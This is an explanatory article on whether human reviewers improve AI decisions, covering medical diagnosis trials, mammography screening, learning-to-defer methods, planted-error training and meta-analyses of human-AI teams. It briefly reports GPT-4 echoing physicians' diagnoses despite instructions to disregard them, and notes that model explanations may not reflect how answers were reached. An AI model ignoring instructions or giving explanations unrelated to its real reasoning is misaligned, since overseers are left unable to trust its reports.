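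Newer models may well have passed that point on written cases. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that physicians who check an AI's work are likely to make it worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports one of the comparisons they relied on, in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases and 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 16% of a subset of 302. A gap that wide leaves physicians few of the model's errors to correct and many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the comparison is with physicians working alone, so it does not show what they would have done with the AI's answer in front of them. Two of the four people who wrote the JAMA essay also have a financial interest in AI, since one runs a medical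 AI company and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

### Planted errors

Good models make few mistakes on test cases, so researchers studying how doctors handle mistakes often have to insert them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had six vignettes to diagnose. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

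Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. The training therefore did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

The trial's title calls this automation bias, which is fair, but the physicians were also useful as reviewers. In the flawed group, the recommendations were sound in only three of the six cases, so copying them would have given the right diagnosis about 50% of the time. The physicians were right 76% of the time. If they did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, they reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. In the error-free group, where copying would presumably have given a perfect score, physicians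 scored nearly ten points lower. The arithmetic of review predicts this pattern, in which reviewers improve on bad advice but make excellent advice slightly worse.

The AI's recommendations were wrong in half of all cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without the flawed recommendations.

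In a study of mammograms, experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious each image looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table below shows the rates these results imply. Its last column applies them to a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on those 40 images.

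| Radiologists' experience | Correction rate | Harmful override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| A lot | 46% | 18% | 71% |

The least experienced radiologists departed from the AI's correct and incorrect suggestions equally often, so their review added only random variation. The most experienced radiologists were only slightly more accurate than the system, which was wrong almost a third of the time.

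Warnings about particular cases may help more than general training. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a traffic light that showed how three other language models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show how much each contributed. If other models can spot the errors, a hospital could also have them correct the recommendation before any physician sees it.

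### Letting the AI use the doctor's opinion

In a 2025 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Lam and colleagues got a more encouraging result by having doctors and AI models learn from each other. They used 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Resident physicians (doctors still training in a specialty) first listed possible diagnoses on their own. Their accuracy improved when they revised their lists after seeing the ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models tested.

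Lam and colleagues also gave the models the pooled lists of several physicians, and the models then put the correct diagnosis first more often. A single physician's list helped less reliably and sometimes made a model's answer worse. This may be because a model picks up a doctor's mistakes as well as insights, and the mistakes of several doctors partly cancel out.

The study was small, and the residents were seeing each case for the second time, which may account for some of their improvement. But it suggests that doctors' opinions contain information the models lack, even when the doctors are less accurate overall. The X-ray experiment suggests the same, because a formula that combined the radiologists' unaided readings with the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.85.

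In both studies, the doctor's knowledge helped when the doctor gave an opinion and something else combined it with the model's output. Reviewers who get poor results may therefore still know something useful. But a doctor who only gives an opinion cannot approve or change the output, so this arrangement would not satisfy a law that requires a person to have the final say. The doctor would also be a poor choice of person to hold accountable for the model's diagnosis.

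### Losing the skill to check

All of these doctors learned to diagnose without AI. If they lose that ability through routine use of AI, they will become worse reviewers. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system for some of their patients. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

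Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and his co-authors cite this pattern as evidence of lost skill. The drop is large for such a short time, but nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload could have changed over those months. The doctors might also have kept their skill but become less attentive when the system was off. A hospital would respond to these problems differently, since practice might restore lost skill but would do little for attention.

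Fading skills could make doctors' review much less accurate. In the DocBot example, doctors who were right 80% of the time lowered the hospital's accuracy from 90% to 84.5%. If their own accuracy fell to 70% and they stayed equally stubborn, they would correct 56% of DocBot's errors and spoil about 20% of its right answers, lowering the hospital's accuracy to about 78%. Doctors who knew their skills had faded might defer more, which would preserve more of DocBot's right answers but let more of its errors through.

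### What written cases leave out

Most of the trials with language models used vignettes. Clinicians had already done part of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include, and nobody had to interview a patient, notice that something looked wrong, or choose which test to order before knowing the results. Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not justify letting an AI diagnose patients without a physician.

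Experiments that give the AI all the relevant information about a case probably favour it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2026 that 21 language models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all this information. The same models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the conditions worth testing for.

A vignette also leaves the doctor with no private information, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. In a clinic, a doctor may have known the patient for ten years, or may notice that the patient is in more pain than he admits. The radiology experiment is unusual because it gave doctors information that the AI lacked, though that information still came from a file.

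Tests that use real patient records are closer to clinical practice than tests that use prepared case descriptions, but they still differ from it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* describes a study of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. Using the notes available when patients first arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. So the AI's advantage does not depend entirely on tidy descriptions. But hospital staff had examined the patients and written the notes, and the physicians in the comparison could not ask questions.

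*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that followed patients to see whether they benefited when clinicians had a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's basic care, to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

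The model appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest. When about 98% of patients do well anyway, even much better diagnosis may barely change the results after two weeks. The model also never treated patients on its own, so the trial cannot show whether the officers were catching the model's mistakes or adding their own.

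## Trials of different ways to organise review

A hospital that wants doctors to review an AI's output has to decide whether to show them the AI's answer before or after they form their own, what explanation to include with it, which cases a doctor sees at all, and what workload and training to set. Researchers have studied all of these choices and found that some popular recommendations help less than one might hope.

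### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

People can anchor on the first answer they see and adjust too little from it. A common suggestion is therefore for reviewers to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, with members of the public judging criminal defendants.

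In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases, with witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

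On the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right judgement, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. The gap was smaller when people reviewed the wrong rating. 43.2% of the judge-first group and 34.2% of the AI-first group changed it to the right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the judge-first group, 49 people had been right on their own, but only 32 were still right after seeing the AI's rating.

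Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, but another 67 changed it to "medium", which was also wrong. An organisation that judged this review by counting overrides would have thought it was going well.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong about three of them. As in the first experiment, people judged those three better before seeing the AI's rating than after, but the advantage disappeared on review. Only 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group corrected all three errors.

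*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, also found that order made little difference. The researchers gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while the others wrote down their own answers and then pasted them into the system along with the case. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticise both.

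Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% before consulting it. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from the scores of physicians who used it. The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI, which appears to be the median. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points between the two orders, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

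The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Agudo and colleagues found the large effect in judgements people made without the AI's rating in front of them. When people were reviewing that rating, order made little difference in their study either.

The remaining difference probably has to do with how good the advice was. Agudo and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, and in those cases anchoring on its answer can only do harm. In the medical trial, the AI usually gave better answers than the physicians, so anchoring usually helped.

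Going second also made the AI less independent. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the physician's answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

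Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer may still be worthwhile. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which this improved people's results, one on releasing defendants before trial and one on choosing healthier meals. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence them, which would be useful to an ombudsman. Agudo and colleagues suggest having the person decide, using the AI to point out possible mistakes, and sending disagreements to someone else. They did not test this, but it resembles the tie-breaking arrangement that Berger and colleagues simulated with good results.

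### What kind of explanation to show

A reviewer might spot a language model's mistakes by reading the reasons it gives for its answers. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats for such explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each (2,020 assessments in total) from a short description and at least one scan.

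One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
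| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think this is because it helped radiologists judge whether the advice was sound. The last column only partly supports this explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The evidence is clearer that the list made errors harder to reject. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give doctors the impression that nothing is missing.

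The radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it worked step by step. It was wrong on four of the 20 cases in that format, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list. The radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for those who saw the list. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether seeing the reasoning itself helped.

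The best format made radiologists more accurate than those working without AI, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. Explanations are also a weak basis for accountability. Spitzer and colleagues note research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a doctor who repeats the explanation to a patient might give a reason that played no part in the diagnosis.

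### Sending scans to one radiologist or two

MASAI, the largest trial of how to divide work between people and AI, took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

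The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
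| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Roughly 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, against 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range for the AI group's rate ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met the researchers' goal of showing that it was no more than 20% higher. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the AI arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

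This is strong evidence that a screening programme can use much less human review without becoming less accurate. But at least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial cannot show what the radiologists added compared with AI alone. They may have corrected many of the AI's errors, or dismissed cancers that the AI had marked. Gommers correctly told the ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing radiologists with AI, but it does not show that the remaining radiologist is necessary either. The trial also introduced the sorting and the marking together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

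Some researchers have simulated screening that relies even less on radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study of past scans in which the AI cleared the scans it rated normal, recalled women with suspicious scans for further tests, and left only the rest to radiologists. Radiologists' workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, while sensitivity was not meaningfully worse. A law that requires a person to approve each result would permit the MASAI arrangement but not this one.

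Another option is to add a human check when the AI flags something suspicious. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 1,345 scans, or 12.4%, for an additional review by senior readers. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 additional cancers. They dismissed about 96% of the flags, usually in no more time than a routine scan takes to read.

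The readers dismissed over half of the flagged scans after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not consider, so the high rate of dismissal may not be a sign of automation neglect. One in five of the women they recalled had cancer, similar to the centre's usual rate. These figures don't show whether the readers missed any cancers in the scans they dismissed.

Replacing a radiologist with AI does not always save work. If the AI replaces the second reader and often disagrees with the first, someone else has to settle the disagreements. Roy, Sossavi and Molière concluded in their 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that using AI to sort scans consistently halves the workload without harming detection, while using it to replace the second reader may just move the work elsewhere. They recommend that screening programmes report the total number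 of human readings alongside accuracy.

### Algorithms that learn when to ask a person

A system that sends every doubtful case to a person does so even when that person would do no better. Learning to defer is meant to solve this problem. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues and describes it as training a model to either make a prediction or leave it to a human.

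The training data contain the facts of each past case, the right answer, and the answer the person gave. From these, the algorithm estimates where the AI tends to be right and where the person does. If only accuracy matters, it should hand over a new case when:

chance that the person is right, given the facts > chance that the AI is right, given the facts

Suppose the bank's AI has a 60% chance of being right about a seasonal business, and Tomas is right about such businesses 75% of the time. The algorithm should give him the file. If the AI is equally unsure about a software company, but Tomas is right about those only half the time, the algorithm should leave the file with the AI. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would treat both files the same way.

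*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tested an algorithm that can hand a case to an expert, with or without guidance from the AI. On medical images that experts had already labelled, the system's accuracy exceeded a baseline of 92.3%, counting each label separately. A more traditional version, which trains the AI first and the rule for handing over cases afterwards, did worse.

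This is early evidence. The paper is, by its own account, the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with expert labels, and the dataset was only moderately large. The test used answers the experts had already given, so it couldn't show whether doctors would read images differently if an algorithm chose their cases.

Learning to defer also needs many of the reviewer's past decisions on cases where the right answer is known, and a bank does not know the right answer for people it refused. A rule learned from Tomas's record might not suit Marta. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes an alternative based on conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A set with several answers shows that the prediction is uncertain. When data were scarce, this approach surpassed the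 accuracy of learning to defer with only 8.7% as many expert labels.

Another limitation of choosing between a person and an AI is that it does not combine what they know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. Suppose the AI knows one fact and the person knows the other. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and must then guess, so each is right half the time. If their guesses are independent, even a rule that picked the right answer whenever either of them gave it would be correct only 75% of the time. If the person told the AI the missing fact, the AI would be right every time.

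What Tomas knows about the roadworks outside Ana's bakery is this kind of fact. The bank would gain more by letting him enter it into the system than by choosing between his answer and the AI's. That would be an example of what Chiodo and colleagues call "involved interaction".

### Giving reviewers a workable job

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon realised that they could not finish. Some said they felt useless, bored or tired.

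The graders then considered checking only some of the answers, but had different ideas about which. Some wanted to check very high and very low marks, others students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and others whatever was easiest or most enjoyable to check. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the graders caught, so the study can't show which approach works best. But it suggests that an employer who sets a workload too heavy for full review should at least say what to check first.

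The graders also helped design a better screen. They wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about. Two of the four groups left out the button for approving each answer, so that nobody would feel obliged to mark everything again. That could make the job more manageable, but some laws might require a person to approve each mark.

Reviewers may not realise that they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write code, and planted defects in some of its work. Some defects made automatic tests fail, while others were silent, meaning the code still passed. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An employer therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

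Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not prove that a lighter workload would have helped. Skill seemed to matter too, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

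### Training with known errors

Seeing a system fail may teach people more than being told that it can. According to *Check the box!*, earlier studies found that people who encountered errors during training later checked the system more and showed less automation bias. Similarly, participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw how their first three solutions had done, and 51% afterwards. But everyone got this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice.

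Any increase in alertness may also be brief. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

An organisation could try to keep reviewers alert by continually planting errors. Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them.

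*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A real target appeared on 10% of the screens. When the researchers added screens with known answers and feedback, the students found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Grouping the added screens together or spreading them out made no difference. Further experiments showed that the benefit depended on the targets on the added screens resembling the real ones.

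That is a problem for reviewing AI, because its next mistake may not look like its previous ones. If a bank planted copies of known errors among the cases its officers review, the officers might get better at finding only those errors.

An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), was less encouraging. It compared two people searching every image with one person searching half as many real images plus a large number of planted targets, with the same workload. The images contained letters or blurred discs that looked a little like tumours. With the discs, planted targets led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from other things, and advised against a clinical trial.

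In signal-detection terms, their participants had mainly lowered their threshold. Becker and colleagues believe their students actually got better at finding targets, but false alarms were so rare in that experiment (about 1%) that a lower threshold might have been hard to detect.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring reviewers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. If every objection had corrected a wrong rating or made a right one wrong, the experts would have improved the ratings' overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time.

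Reviewers also need to be free to act on what they find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers' careers should not suffer when they override the AI, and that organisations should audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with it, to check for rubber-stamping. These recommendations are sensible, but none of these trials tested them, since their participants could override the AI without worrying about a manager.

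More freedom to override would not necessarily make decisions more accurate. If pressure from his manager led Tomas to drop half of his 145 overrides at random, the bank would make about 12 more correct decisions per 1,000, because his overrides introduce more errors than they fix. But he would be signing some refusals he thought were wrong, and could not honestly defend them to the ombudsman.

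## All the experiments pooled, and the human-made answers they are scored against

People improved on the AI's judgements of beer reviews but made its lie detection worse, and trials with doctors also had mixed results. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for reasons the results differ. Its conclusions depend on the quality of the experiments and on the answers that researchers counted as correct, which often came from other people.

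### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment might report the percentage of right answers, another the average error of a forecast, and a third a mark out of seven. To combine them, researchers need a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which compares a difference between two averages with the amount by which individual people's scores vary:

g ≈ (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

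The full formula includes a small correction, because the plain ratio tends to be too large in small samples. Suppose loan officers working alone get 75% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and officers with AI get 80%. Then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means people with AI did worse than the comparison.

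The conversion loses some information. At a branch where officers' scores vary by only 5 points, the same gain from 75% to 80% would give a g of 1. So g measures how large an effect is compared with the differences between people, but a bank can't use it alone to work out how many more loans it will get right.

### The first 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so the analysis covers 370 effects.

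| People with AI, compared with | All 370 effects | AI was better alone (249) | People were better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 (not significant) | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| Whichever was better alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(Some figures that ought to match differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

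On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. The plausible range was 0.53 to 0.74 for augmentation and −0.39 to −0.07 for synergy.

The second row matters most to an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system. Its overall average of 0.30 is not much use because it mixes very large gains where people were better than the AI with losses where they were worse. The middle column applies to an organisation that bought its system because it outperforms the staff, and there adding a person made the results worse. In over 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are quite directly relevant to human review.

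The fake-review and bird experiments described earlier show the same split. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, but people with its advice reached 90% on the birds, where unaided people beat the AI, and only 69% on the reviews, where they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people were not simply averaging their own answers with the AI's, since an average can never beat the better of the two and would have been 77% on the birds. The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 birds, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes to reach 90%. On the hotel reviews, they introduced four more mistakes per 100 than they corrected.

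Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Berger and colleagues' formula assumes, among other things, that people and the AI err independently. Under its assumptions, the results can't be explained just by people having more right answers of their own on the birds, because no single pair of rates for rejecting wrong advice and adopting right advice fits both tasks. So either people judged the advice about birds better, or they tended to recognise the birds that the AI got wrong.

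### How much the results vary

Results varied widely around the average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effects for decision tasks scored by accuracy, and they beat the AI alone in 165 (52%). Many of those successes involved people who were better than the AI to begin with, but they are common enough that a bank has to test its own reviewers instead of assuming they do harm.

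Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, went better than tasks in which they chose between options or gave a number (average synergy was 0.19 compared with −0.27). The gain on creative tasks was not itself statistically significant, and it is weak evidence about approving loans or reading scans. Showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference. Expertise made no significant difference either, with average synergy of −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

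Journals may prefer studies in which AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this for augmentation, so the true average may be lower than 0.64. They found no such signs for synergy, where this preference would have inflated the average.

### The update on generative AI

Those experiments mostly used older AI that sorts images or predicts numbers. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (plausible range 0.45 to 0.61), and synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

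The synergy figure is based only on the 171 effects, from 54 experiments, that include a measure of the AI alone. Researchers who measure the AI alone may differ in other ways from those who don't. The size of the loss also depends on a few unusual experiments, and without eight of them the average is −0.20. That is still a loss, and it is close enough to the 2024 result that the earlier finding is hard to attribute to old technology.

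In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, a possible sign of progress. The update shows no sign that this rise continued, but the two analyses are only loosely comparable because they involve different types of AI.

AI agents did most of the work on the update. They found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the titles and abstracts, accepted 420 after looking at the full papers, and copied out the numbers from those. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from another company check 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and the check found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

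Finding no errors in a sample of 30 is encouraging, but the error rate could still be as high as one paper in ten. Two AI models may also make the same mistakes. Larger checks by independent people would be useful, particularly for papers that the agents wrongly left out, because no later stage can recover them.

### Explanations and divided work

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, synergy averaged −0.25 when the AI explained its output and −0.21 when it did not, which is no real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less effort on the subject. In the update, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002).

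Both could be right. A language model can give reasons in ordinary prose, which may be more useful than older systems' explanations. But if explanations just make people follow the AI more often, and the AI is usually right, augmentation will rise even if nobody gets better at spotting its errors. The update reports no matching link between explanations and synergy.

Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task from the start. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the plausible range ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the average is almost uninformative. The experiments themselves are more interesting:

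| Experiment | Division of work | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Physical therapists comment on what the AI has measured, and the AI then assesses the patient | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI classifies the images it expects to handle better than a person, and people classify the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI summarises a post and a person edits the summary | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

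In the first two, the AI was better than people, and the combination still beat both. Ordinary review usually makes things worse in that situation. The therapists supplied information before the AI decided, and Hemmer and colleagues' system worked like the learning-to-defer methods, which select the cases a person sees, so neither had a person approve every output. The third, in which a person revised what the AI had produced, is closest to ordinary review, and people did better when they wrote the summaries themselves. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone similarly says that combinations succeed when each side does the part it is better at.

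The update also linked divided work to greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues describe all these comparisons as exploratory. They tested many features one at a time, without correcting for the chance that some would look important by luck. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The synergy result would no longer be significant with two tests, while the result for explanations would still be significant with 25. Researchers also did not assign these features at random across the pool, so experiments with divided work may have had easier tasks or better AI. Given this evidence, an organisation could reasonably try dividing the work, but it should compare the results with those of its existing process before switching.

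### When the answer key is wrong

All these averages depend on researchers knowing the right answers. Sometimes they had a record of what happened, such as the maths scores that Sele and Chugunova's participants tried to predict. Often they had to rely on human judgement, such as that of the panel of five specialists in the radiology experiment. Human judges make mistakes, and each mistake can make a right answer count as wrong.

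Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 960 right, but the answer key is wrong on 50 of the questions. If the AI is just as accurate on those 50 as on the others, the results look like this:

| | Key is right (950) | Key is wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 912, scored as right | 48, scored as wrong |
| AI is wrong | 38, scored as wrong | 2, scored as right |

The AI scores 914 out of 1,000, or 91.4%, although its true accuracy is 96%. It appears to have made 86 mistakes, but 48 of those are errors in the answer key.

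A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key then overturns 20 of those 48 right answers and changes nothing else. Her score rises to 93.4%, and the researchers record 20 corrections. But all 20 overrides were harmful, and they lowered true accuracy to 94%.

A faulty answer key can also make human review look worse than it is. Developers often train an AI on labels from the same source as the key, and the AI may then learn the key's mistakes. A reviewer who corrects one of those mistakes is marked wrong. Faulty keys could therefore have made review look better or worse than it was in the pooled experiments, depending on whether people or the AI shared more of the key's errors. Errors that neither shares matter less, because they make real differences look smaller without reversing them.

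A faulty key also gives the wrong break-even point. To break even, a reviewer's correction rate would have to be about 11 times the harmful override rate at the measured accuracy of 91.4%, but 24 times that rate at the true accuracy of 96%. An organisation that trusted the key could therefore keep a reviewer who was making its decisions worse.

### How often keys are wrong

The best-known early count of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers then reviewed each one, or each one in a sample where there were too many. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings, with about 6% for ImageNet,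 the most famous collection of labelled photographs. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels the software passed.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking of the models they tested did not change. But the larger models had learned to repeat systematic labelling mistakes, so on the mislabelled images they matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

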